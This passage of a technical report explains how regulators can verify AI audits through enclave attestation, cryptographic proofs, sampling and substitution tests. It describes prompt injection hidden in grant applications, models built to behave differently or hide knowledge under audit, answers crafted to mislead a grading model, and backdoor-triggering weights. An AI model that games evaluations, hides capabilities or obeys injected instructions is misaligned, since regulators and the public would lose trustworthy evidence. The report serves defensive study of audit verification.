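The relay fails if the report includes a hash of the shared secret. The developer's separate connection to the enclave uses a different secret, such as 56, so the report would contain the hash of 56, while the regulator would expect the hash of 39.

The main obstacle is the timing of the report. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, studied designs that send the report during the handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection. They tested seven choices of what to include in the report, including random numbers from the client, the server's public key and several combinations. ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, found an attack on all seven. The keys that protect the questions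 depend on the completed handshake, so a report sent earlier can't include them. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake.

The researchers told the first affected company in October 2025. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves, on both AMD and Intel chips. By September 2026, Sardar and colleagues had listed 14 published entries about attestation during the handshake, some of them covering the same flaw. One company had moved to attestation after the handshake, and a proposed internet standard had been withdrawn by its authors. Sardar and colleagues considered Meta's service still vulnerable. Its updated design combined a random number from the client with the server's public key, one of the seven choices that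 failed.

The researchers also compare the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with BadRAM's 5.3, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are a poor basis for this ranking. TEE.fail has no score because the manufacturers exclude physical attacks. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by the confidential-computing company Anjuna, objects that the researchers broke one way of building a connection, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna is right, and a regulator can choose a better design.

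TLSLatch, Gu and colleagues' system, attests that the server's temporary public key came from inside the enclave, and holds back outgoing data until this check succeeds. A stolen signing key is then not enough to impersonate the enclave, because the temporary private key is secret and lasts for only one connection. Schnabl and colleagues' audit enclave does not rely on TLS. The regulator instead encrypts the questions with the enclave's own public key, but the matching private key must still be kept secret.

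An attacker can also divert a connection to a different machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found this problem in Intel's version of attested TLS and in a proposed standard, both of which replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence. The client learns that it has reached an enclave running the right program, but not whose enclave it is. Checking reports against a list of approved chips prevents this. Sakurai argues that such a list would also help against relays, because nobody could physically extract a key from a guarded machine. But a key can also leak through software, and the relay would then present a genuine report from an approved chip.

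The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, now has a working group on attested TLS. According to Sardar (2026), it is the organisation's first group whose charter includes formal analysis.

### A flaw beneath the measurement

The measurement covers the software that a virtual machine loads, but the processor's behaviour also depends partly on microcode, a layer of instructions inside the chip. Manufacturers fix bugs by issuing signed microcode patches. In February 2025 Google researchers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-56161, in how several generations of AMD chips checked these signatures. The flaw let anyone with administrator rights on the host load their own microcode, including on servers that ran SEV-SNP enclaves.

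To sign a patch, AMD signs its hash, so the hash function must make it infeasible to find another patch with the same hash. AMD had used AES-CMAC, which provides this protection only if its key is secret, and the chips used an example key from a public standard. Leaving out a constant, the function processes a patch's last block *m* as

*h* = *E*(*s* ⊕ *m*),

where *s* depends on the earlier blocks, *E* is encryption with the known key and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Anyone who knows the key can also compute the decryption function *D*. An attacker can therefore rewrite the earlier blocks, calculate the new *s* and choose

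*m* = *D*(*h*) ⊕ *s*.

The patch then has the same hash as before, and AMD's signature still fits.

Google's demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. The researchers also marked the result as invalid so that nobody could use it against properly written software, but an attacker could leave out that precaution. The audit enclave creates its encryption keys from random numbers, so a developer that could predict those numbers might be able to decrypt the questions. Other patches could change how the processor compares numbers and so change the score. In each case, the enclave would still load the right program and the chip would still sign the right hash.

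AMD issued new microcode and firmware, and a verifier can confirm the fix from the version numbers in the attestation report. A regulator that checked only the program's hash could not tell a patched chip from a vulnerable one.

### Reviews of services in use

| Review | Effort | High | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits on WhatsApp Private Processing | 12 engineer-weeks | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
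| NCC Group on Google's Private AI Compute | 100 person-days | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

These counts do not show that Google's service is safer. NCC Group's review excluded the platform based on AMD's enclaves, and most of the serious problems at WhatsApp were in how Meta had configured and checked such a platform. The two auditing firms also rate severity differently.

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 findings and partly fixed four. The eight it left open were all of low or informational severity. It only partly fixed two high-severity findings, the lack of reproducible builds and the app's failure to check that a chip belonged to Meta. Meta now publishes a list of its authorised machines so that outsiders can look for suspicious ones. NCC Group also reviewed WhatsApp's service. *Writing Help*, from heise online, reports that NCC Group found unnecessary network interfaces, which a compromised host could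 have used to take data out of the enclaves.

In Google's design, the user's phone relies on Google to verify the first server's attestation report. Google's central management system, Borg Prime, checks the report and issues a token, and another Google service decrypts the user's request only if it has this token. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives strong protection against a rogue employee, and that user data is safe "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". This exception is crucial in an audit because the whole organisation is under audit, so a regulator would have to verify the reports itself.

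Outsiders also had limited ways to check Google's claims. Auditors needed access to internal systems, so only Google and the people it admitted could tell whether the service was running approved software. Google demonstrated crashes over a shared screen to show that they did not expose user data. The reviewers could not determine whether the log covered all the configuration files that affect security. Google describes the external audit as a first step and plans to let outsiders verify more.

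Apple's Private Cloud Compute already gives outsiders more to examine. Apple publishes every production build in a transparency log, and users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements match it. Researchers can run the software in a virtual environment on their own computers, though they may still miss a hidden flaw. Apple originally ran the service only on its own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that some of the work will now run on Google Cloud, in collaboration with Google and NVIDIA, so reviewers will also have to consider other companies' hardware and data centres.

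### Withdrawing trust in chips and old audits

An attestation report that was convincing last year may come from a chip that experts no longer trust, and the report itself won't show this. Manufacturers publish security bulletins, minimum safe firmware versions and lists of revoked certificates. The regulator's software has to fetch this information and reject any report that doesn't meet the latest requirements.

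Manufacturers do not always withdraw trust from vulnerable chips promptly. In 2022 researchers found that Intel's attestation system still treated vulnerable machines as trustworthy months after the flaws became public. Hess and colleagues report that extracted keys for some AMD chips were freely available online, while AMD continued to issue seven-year certificates for those chips. A regulator therefore needs its own list of chips and versions to reject.

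There also has to be a way to revoke programs. WhatsApp's app originally accepted any version that had ever been in the log, so an engineer could have brought back an old one with a known flaw. Trail of Bits suggested requiring a minimum version and, in the longer term, letting log entries expire after 24 hours. It also suggested that the certificates enclaves use in their connections expire after about an hour. Unlike revocation, expiry limits the damage from a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft.

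These measures protect new connections, but people may rely on an audit's result for years. Suppose an enclave signs a score of 3% in March, and the regulator puts the report in a public, dated log. If the chip's key first leaks in June, the March report is still good evidence, just as a dated proof is after its curve is broken. If researchers instead discover in June that the chip has had a microcode flaw since it was made, the date doesn't help, because the developer might already have known about the flaw in March. The signature can't show whether anybody used it.

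Regulators should keep complete attestation reports as well as scores. If someone finds a flaw in a chip, firmware or program, regulators can then find every audit that used it, mark those audits as doubtful and repeat them on a repaired system. The repeat audits need new questions if the flaw could have exposed the old ones. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that one report can still be relied on if another is discredited. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak the model's weights and the audit questions.

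## Whether the audited model is the one in use

Binding is the link between the model that the regulator audited and the model that answers users. Without it, a regulator can have a valid proof or a genuine attestation report and still know nothing about the replies users get. For example, if model A scores 3% on the secret test and the developer then serves model B, the score is still true of A but doesn't measure the model people are using.

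Binding is easy to confuse with attestation because both involve comparing hashes. An attestation report identifies the software that one enclave loaded. A developer may serve users from thousands of other machines, and the audit enclave's report gives no information about them.

Programmers call this kind of gap time-of-check to time-of-use. In the standard example, a program with administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, and the program overwrites that instead, even though its check was correct when made. The usual fix is to open the file first and then check the open file, which leaves no time for a swap.

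Months can pass between an AI model's audit and its use. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. In it, a company fine-tunes a model for safety, which reduces its performance somewhat. The company reports the safety results, then serves the version without the fine-tuning.

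### What can change after the audit

The developer's commitment fixes the weights, but a reply also depends on the software around them.

| Component | A change that could matter | What the commitment would have to include |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation | The model stops refusing some requests | A hash of the prompt |
| Adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of the model | The model regains suppressed knowledge | A hash of each adapter |
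| Quantised serving copy | Rounding changes some answers | A hash of the copy that users get |
| Router, which picks a model for each request | Some requests go to an untested model | The routing program and a hash of every model |
| Filter | Dangerous replies are no longer blocked | The filter's code and weights |
| Tools, such as web search | The model looks up facts it does not know | A list of tools, though the web itself keeps changing |
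| Sampling settings | The model reasons for longer or picks words more randomly | The settings file |

A change to the system prompt is the hardest case. A developer could argue that the prompt is only more input, so the audited model has not changed. A regulator could reply that users interact with the model and the prompt together, so a new prompt makes a new system.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes affect behaviour. They repeatedly asked models to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Models pick the options at different rates, so the frequencies act as a fingerprint. They then changed the prompts or settings of four models, kept the models themselves the same, and compared the new fingerprints with the old ones, running 100 trials per model for each change. After minor changes, such as a neutral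 system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still matched its old fingerprint in at least 69% of trials. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase, DeepSeek Flash matched in at most 1%.

This statistical standard is too strict for the regulator's claim, because even a harmless prompt can make a new system, and a preference for one colour over another has little to do with dangerous knowledge. The regulator needs to know whether the score would stay the same after the change. If the model scored 3% because its system prompt told it to refuse questions about chemistry, removing that prompt invalidates the audit. If it also scored 3% with prompts that urged it to answer, a new prompt is much less worrying, unless it is long enough to supply the chemistry the model lacks. The regulator can therefore test with several prompts, as well as with none, and require a new audit only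 for changes outside the range it tested.

Researchers who audit commercial services sometimes use a different standard for which changes matter. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) ignores changes to randomness and reasoning effort because they do not earn a dishonest company extra money when it bills by the token. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) treats reasoning effort as something customers should be able to audit. Regulators should care about it too, because a model that reasons for longer may answer more of the dangerous questions.

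### Looking for substitution from outside

The easiest way to detect a swap is to compare replies from the live service with replies from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Because of random sampling, even two identical copies rarely write the same text. The test therefore checks whether replies from different sources are less alike than replies from the same source, and measures likeness by counting the positions where two texts match.

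Suppose the trusted copy answers a prompt with "cat" and "car", and the service answers with "dog" and "dot". Each source's two replies match at 2 positions. Across the two sources, only "cat" and "dot" share a letter in the same position, so the average over the four combinations is 0.25. The test statistic is

2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5.

If both sources ran the same model, the statistic would be close to 0 on average. The auditor can estimate how large a value chance alone could produce by shuffling the replies between the two groups many times and recalculating the statistic each time.

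In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at telling a 16-bit model from a 32-bit one. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 Llama endpoints (points of access to a model) at nine companies, for less than a dollar per audit. Replies from eleven endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had published. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would explain fewer than one of these. But the test does not identify the cause, which could be quantisation, a software error or a different model.

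Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. They trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of a model, but the classifiers recognised quantised copies about half the time, no better than chance. The equality test also did worse than in the earlier simulations. For smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time. For larger ones, it worked when the copy produced every reply, but when the copy produced only 20% of them, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

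*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found cruder substitutions in unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. The study found 17 of these services in 187 research papers and tested three. It compared the replies from 24 endpoints to selected questions with those of known models, and 11 endpoints failed. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known substitutions, this method missed 5% of them and the equality test missed 18.67%.

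An endpoint that passes may still behave differently from the official model. The method identified the model at all three services as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. The services may have run the right weights with different settings or software.

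The newest tests are cheap and, under controlled conditions, accurate. Miao and colleagues sent five prompts 50 times each to compare 16 current models in 240 claimed-and-substitute pairs. For the four models they costed, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method looks for services that use a substitute model for only some replies. For pairs of models that it could tell apart well, it detected substitution in 30% of replies 85% of the time on average. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because their quantisation and low-level software differed. A regulator that used such a test would have to investigate many harmless differences.

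These methods suit a customer who suspects a reseller and can compare its replies with those of the official service. The regulator suspects the official service, so it needs another source of trusted replies. The audit enclave could provide one by answering the same prompts and signing the results. But a developer that learns the prompts can send them to the audited model and everything else to another. Miao and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite an attack called GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Outside tests can give useful warnings, but passing them is weak evidence that the audited model is the one in use.

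### Evidence for every reply

The strictest remedy is to attach a proof or a signed enclave report to every reply, so that the model is checked each time it is used. Schnabl and colleagues' design does this with an enclave. Cai and colleagues measured how much confidential mode slows an H100 GPU running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With 64 simultaneous requests, speed fell by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With one request at a time, it fell by about 15%. A commercial service could accept this slowdown, but the regulator has to trust chips that the developer may own.

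Proofs do not require trust in the chip, and their cost has fallen quickly.

| System | Year | Model | Time to prove one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL | 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes |
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes |
| Sable | 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 0.02 seconds |
| FlashProve | 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion parameters used per token | 0.009 seconds |

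The EZKL figure comes from South and colleagues, and the zkLLM figure comes from Jin and colleagues. The table gives only a rough idea of the improvement, because the 2026 figures are averages over long texts and the systems ran on different hardware. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and FlashProve's do not cover the random choice of words.

Even the 2026 systems need a lot of hardware at scale. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, each totaling 500 tokens of prompt and reply. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, proving all of them would take about 53 GPUs running continuously, while generating the replies would take less than one. A service with a billion requests a day would need about 53,000 extra GPUs.

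A proof for every reply also leaves some of the software around the model unchecked. If the developer adds a hidden system prompt, the model's input differs from what the user typed, so the proof has to include the prompt or its hash. A router or filter needs its own proof or has to run inside an enclave.

### Checking a random sample

Checking only some replies is much cheaper. If a fraction *f* of replies comes from another model, a randomly chosen reply is genuine with probability 1 − *f*. All *k* randomly chosen replies are genuine with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one substitution is

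1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of replies come from a substituted model, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. Proving 300 of the 500-token requests would take one GPU about 23 minutes. For a 20% substitution, which the equality test could not detect, 14 checks are enough to reach 95%. Sampling works much better here because each proof shows whether one reply is consistent with the audited model, while the equality test relies on finding a faint pattern across many replies.

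Rarer substitution takes more checks to detect. Detecting a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks, and a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million. Sampling can therefore show that a developer does not routinely swap models to save money, but not that it never gives a dangerous model to one favoured customer. The regulator can improve its chances of catching such a case by checking more of the replies on risky subjects such as biology.

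The formula holds only if the provider cannot predict which replies the regulator will check. If the provider recognises 90% of the checks and answers those with the audited model, only 30 of 300 checks can reveal a substitution, and the chance of catching one that affects 1% of replies falls from 95% to 26%. A regulator that sends its own test prompts runs this risk, because its account, timing or style of question may identify it.

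It is safer for the regulator to choose which replies to check after the provider has sent them. The provider signs every reply, and the regulator later draws a random sample from those sent to real users. The users, or their apps, should keep the signed copies, because a provider that supplied the list could leave out replies from a substituted model. The regulator would be reading people's conversations, so it would need their consent or a way to run the checks without seeing the text.

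### Proving replies later

South and colleagues' scheme uses a hash of a model's weights to link its test score to its later replies. The developer first proves that the model produced each answer in the evaluation, then publishes the hash with either the individual proofs or a single proof of the overall score. When serving users, the developer stores each input, output and hash, which adds almost no overhead, and sends the reply immediately. It produces the proof later, an approach the researchers call "predict, then prove". A user or regulator can challenge any reply, and the developer fails the challenge if it cannot prove that a model with the published hash produces that reply.

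South and colleagues acknowledge that the later proof shows only that the developer has the audited model and that this model can produce the reply, not that it produced the reply at the time. If a user asks for the capital of France, a cheap model and the audited one will both answer "Paris". A developer could use the cheap model whenever it expected the two to agree and still pass most challenges. The researchers argue that this makes little difference in practice if there are enough varied challenges. This seems right for safety, because a reply that the audited model would also have given is no more dangerous when it comes from a different model.

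Random sampling creates a bigger loophole. A language model that picks words at random can produce almost any text with some tiny probability, so proving that the audited model can produce a given reply may rule out very little. To close the loophole, the developer has to commit to the random numbers before the model answers, and the proof has to use those numbers.

The original implementation uses EZKL, which relies on the BN254 curve. That curve is now suspect, but a regulator could use the scheme with a hash-based proof system instead.

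### Recording now and recomputing later

AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues released in March 2026, replaces the proof with a recording that an enclave can check. It covers fine-tuning as well as inference. Fine-tuning makes it harder to tie an audit to the model in use, because companies often adapt a model for particular customers and each adapted version has a new hash that isn't in any audit report.

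During inference, AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks and records the activations that pass from one block to the next. During fine-tuning, it also divides the training steps into blocks and records the gradients (which indicate how to adjust each weight), the weights and the optimiser's internal state. The provider immediately sends the client hashes of these records and stores the records. Later, the client picks some blocks, and an enclave recomputes them from the recorded inputs and checks that the results match the records within a tolerance. Each block's output is the next block's input, so a false record must contradict the computation somewhere in the chain, which starts from the published hash of the base model and the client's data.

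| | Fine-tuning | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for the provider | 11–36% | 4–15% |
| Storage | 131–304 GB per 2,048 training examples | 0.8–3.8 MB per request |
| Time for an enclave to check one block | 21–122 seconds | 6–27 seconds |

These figures are for two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The enclave needed only 16 GB of memory because it loads one block at a time, so the method could work for models too large to fit in an enclave.

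The researchers calculated that checking 5% of blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. Small changes are harder to find. If a provider altered 10% of the weights at a single training step, checking half of all blocks would have between a 50% and 75% chance of catching it, depending on block size.

The same problem affects inference. Suppose a model has eight blocks and the provider tampers with one of them in 1% of replies. A client that checks one random block per reply needs about 2,400 checks for a 95% chance of catching the tampering. If the provider swaps the whole model in those replies, the client needs about 300.

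Like other sampling methods, AFTUNE works only if the provider can't predict which blocks will be checked. Jin and colleagues warn that if the client starts checking during training, the provider can see when and how often the enclave runs, and may learn which blocks are likely to go unchecked. They recommend waiting until the provider has submitted all its hashes. A live service has no end point, but a regulator could treat each day's replies as a batch and choose its sample after the day has ended.

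The client still has to trust the enclave (Intel's SGX and TDX in the prototype), and a provider with a stolen key could forge the enclave's reports. AFTUNE can verify that an adapted model came from the audited one through the declared training, but not whether that training brought back the dangerous knowledge. To find out, the regulator has to run its test again on the adapted model.

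## Whether the verified statement answers the audit's question

The regulator now has a true score for the model that answers users. What it wanted to know is whether the model could help someone make, say, a chemical weapon. A score below 5% supports the answer "no" only if several further premises hold, and neither a proof nor an enclave can check them:

- **The questions cover the knowledge that matters.** If 40 of the 1,000 questions concern one nerve agent, a model that gets those 40 right and all the others wrong scores 4% and passes.
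- **A wrong answer means that the model doesn't know.** It might have refused to answer or hidden what it knew.
- **The threshold is low enough.** Somebody has to show that a model scoring 4.9% adds little to what people can already do.
- **The test resembles real use.** Users may have web search, expert friends and weeks to spend on follow-up questions.
- **No other model matters.** The company may be running a more capable one internally.

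Statistics can help a little with the first premise. If the regulator drew its questions at random from a large pool, passing all 49 would make it unlikely that the model could answer more than about 6% of the pool. But chemists would have to judge whether the pool contains what a weapon-maker needs. As for the second premise, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* warns that a developer could build a model to behave differently under audit.

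Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about treaties in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They write that even if inspectors can robustly verify that a model scores below some limit, someone still needs to analyse separately whether the limit addresses the policy concern.

### Data that the prover chose

In many audits, the regulator writes the questions but the developer holds the data. Suppose a bank's lending model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The bank picks 50 approved and 50 rejected applicants from each group and proves that the model approves both groups at the same rate on this dataset. The proof is sound, and the applicants and decisions are real, but the gap has disappeared only because of how the bank selected the applicants. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*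 (2025) cites a 2020 study by Fukuchi and colleagues, which found that biased samples like this can fool auditors.

Veridise's *Identifying common vulnerabilities in zkVMs* explains that a zkVM often lacks the information needed to check whether its inputs are factual. The program therefore has to publish the inputs, or a hash of them, so that somebody can check them outside the proof.

One such check is a digital signature from whoever created the data. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe C2PA, a standard that lets a camera sign each photograph together with its time and location. Cropping or resizing the photograph breaks the link to the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the edited version, but then the auditor has to trust the software. AI datasets go through many such changes before training,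 and Balan and colleagues knew of no system that could verify the whole chain from raw data to a model's replies.

Signatures would not have exposed the bank, because every record in its sample was genuine. The regulator needs to control which records are selected. It can do this by supplying the dataset itself, as *Show Me You Comply* proposes. In that scheme, the regulator approves a set of inputs, and each proof shows that its input belongs to that set.

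If only the bank has the data, the two sides can choose the sample using public randomness, such as an unpredictable number that a trusted service publishes at a fixed time. The bank first commits to its full list of applicants, and the number then determines the sample. With 100 random applicants from each group, the gap would vanish or reverse in fewer than 1% of samples. The bank could still leave rejected applicants off the list before committing to it, so some applicants should check that their own records are there.

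*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) shows how to measure how much of this problem remains. It compares the "honest" gap, which a company would report if it submitted its real decisions, with the "measured" gap, which comes from the records a dishonest company submits. Random checks on the records give a calculable chance of catching a company whose two gaps differ by more than a chosen amount.

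Another approach, *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), avoids using a particular dataset. It calculates limits on a model's unfairness from the model's weights and some summary information about the inputs. It proved the result for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Somebody still has to supply the summary information honestly, but a few statistics are easier to check against outside sources than a million private records.

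A proof's name can also suggest more than the proof establishes. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a "proof of training" for language models. The public statement consists of an architecture, a training objective, a set of evaluation texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score, so the proof establishes how well the finished weights do on those texts, but not which data the developer trained on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the computation these proofs require does not grow with the number of training steps, which is an advantage. It also describes a setup in which the auditor chooses the inputs, which prevents the bank's trick.

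### When the answer depends on an expert or a laboratory

The regulator's test has short answers that a program can grade. A more realistic test might ask for a full laboratory procedure, and a chemist would have to judge whether it works. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proved that no general method can verify claims in zero knowledge when their truth depends on an outside judgement or measurement.

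In one of their examples, a company wants to prove that its secret, AI-designed molecule passes a set of laboratory tests. The laboratory can be pictured as an enormous table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, where 0 means a pass. The entries are random, so nobody can predict one without looking it up. The company claims to know a row of all zeros.

A cheat can pick any row, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise follow the honest procedure. The verifier can expose the lie only by looking up entries in that row, which reveals the molecule. Because the verifier can't tell in advance whether the company is cheating, it has to make the same lookups when the company is honest. Any procedure that reliably catches cheats therefore reveals the secret too, so no method works for every such claim, though particular claims may have enough structure to avoid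 the problem.

The laboratory can fix this by signing each question together with its answer. The company can then prove that it holds valid signatures on passing results without showing the verifier the molecule. In an AI audit, chemists could sign their grades in the same way, and the developer could prove the total without publishing any dangerous procedures. The verifier would have to trust the signers, who see the secret material, to sign only genuine answers and protect their keys. Human graders are also less consistent than a table, so if the rules allow resubmission, a developer could resubmit the same answer until a chemist signs the grade it wants.

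### Proving that something did not happen

Some rules forbid an activity altogether. For example, a treaty might ban training runs above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a direct ban on dangerous development would be better, but people understand the dangers too poorly to enforce one, so rules usually target size instead. The EU's AI Act also uses size, setting a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, and relies on developers to report their own totals.

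*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a way to check those totals. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step, while network taps installed by the auditor hash the traffic between servers. Once this record is final, the auditor reveals a random choice of steps. The developer reruns them from stored weights, and a zkVM checks randomly chosen numbers against the hashes. The zkVM checks the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, so the proof does not need a quantised copy.

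The protocol produces three types of proof. A "genesis" proof covers one training step on examples that the auditor picks, and shows that the declared procedure runs on the real machines. Step proofs cover the randomly chosen steps. An "ex-ante attestation" enforces a limit that the developer declared at the start, using a running total

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + *f*(*t*), with *F*(*t*) never above the limit,

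where *f*(*t*) is the number of operations in step *t*.

Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating. If 1% of steps are false, the probability that 1,000 checks miss all of them is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, 1,000 checks have only a 1% chance of finding it. Hidden computation is easier to catch. A developer that trains on ten times as much data as it declared has to use undeclared data in nine steps out of ten, so two checks have a 99% chance of exposing it.

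Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a $100 million run that trains a model with 405 billion parameters:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' arithmetic exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million |
| A mix of about 10,600 spot checks, mostly of single operations | $326,000 |
| Checks aimed only at hidden computation | $15,000–25,000 |
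| 1,000 random checks of full steps | About $14 million |

They estimate the total overhead at 2–10%, which includes the mix of spot checks that takes little compute but not the 1,000 full ones. They extrapolated the largest part of this overhead from a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, but list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the step that calculates how to adjust the weights, which nobody has yet done for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

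Even a finished version of the protocol would establish facts about only one declared run. If the developer trained a second model in a building without network taps, every proof about the first would still verify. The protocol assumes the auditor can observe every link between servers, and it includes no check for undeclared clusters.

Another gap is that a developer could do half the training in secret, commit to the result as its "starting weights", and declare only the other half. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave a check on the origin of these weights to a later upgrade.

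To show that no forbidden run took place, inspectors have to account for all the hardware that could have carried it out. Baker and colleagues divide this task into four parts: verifying that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, verifying that they have the required properties, accounting for all use of known data centres, and establishing that there are no hidden ones. A cheat will choose whichever part is weakest. If inspectors would catch 99% of cheating at known sites but find only 30% of hidden sites, a government that wants to cheat will build a hidden one and face a 30% chance of detection, however good the proofs at known sites are.

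Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden sites through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, supplemented by satellite images. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to hide a data centre. A domestic regulator has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because testing a company's public products reveals nothing about models the company uses only internally.

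### Genuine scores from manipulated text

An evaluator can run exactly as specified and still give the wrong answer if someone wrote its input to mislead it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score funding applications. The agency keeps the model and scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but applicants and appeal boards want evidence that the agency used the ones it declared.

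Bicakci's design runs the model in an enclave and issues a signed record for each application. The record links hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and the model's output to a measurement that covers the model and the scoring criteria. An appeal board can use the record to check that nobody substituted another model or changed the score afterwards.

But an applicant could use prompt injection, hiding "assign maximum score" in white text on a white page or in the file's metadata. If the model followed this instruction, the enclave would sign the inflated score, and all the hashes would match. Bicakci therefore includes a cleaning step, which removes invisible content, looks for phrases that resemble instructions and adds a list of anything suspicious to the record. The step runs outside the enclave, so the appeal board has to repeat it on the original file to check that it was done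 properly.

Bicakci acknowledges that the cleaning rules can't cover every trick. He cites a study by Sandström and Thelwall, which found that language models' scores partly agreed with those of human experts but also varied with a proposal's framing, its length and signs of the applicant's institution. An applicant can exploit such biases openly, without any trick. The design leaves the final decision to a human panel, which can notice that a weak proposal has received a strange score.

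The same thing could happen in a safety audit if a language model graded the answers. The audited model writes the text that the grader reads, so a developer could train it to add remarks that cause the grader to mark correct answers wrong. The regulator in the running example avoids this by comparing short answers with a fixed key. With longer answers, it could have people regrade a random sample.

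### What secrecy hides from the auditor

Because a zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the agreed statement is true, the auditor can't come across a problem it didn't think to ask about. In the training protocol, for instance, the auditor never sees the weights, the data or the intermediate results, and sees the architecture only as a hash.

Someone with full access might notice much of what a proof hides, including the huge weights that can trigger a backdoor through rounding. They could also read the model's answers, which can be just as revealing. Suppose a model answers 30 of the regulator's 1,000 questions correctly. If the other 970 answers are confused guesses, the model probably lacks the knowledge, but if 900 of them are refusals, it may know a great deal and need only a cleverer prompt. An audit that releases only the total score would report 3% in both cases.

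Baker and colleagues also ask whether a model is open to misuse because somebody removed its safeguards by fine-tuning or because the safeguards never worked. The model's behaviour alone may not settle this. The answer affects what the regulator should do next, and finding it requires the model's training history.

The regulator can recover some of this information by asking for more outputs. The test program could count refusals separately, or the developer could release a random sample of full answers. With a system like ZkAudit, the regulator could also ask for the largest weight in each layer. But each of these checks is designed for a problem somebody has already thought of, and each extra output reveals a little more about the model. A few vetted experts could search for unanticipated problems by examining the model itself at a secure site. This gives up part of the secrecy that the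 cryptography was meant to preserve, so it makes most sense for models where an undiscovered flaw would do more harm than a leak.

### When a narrow claim is worth having

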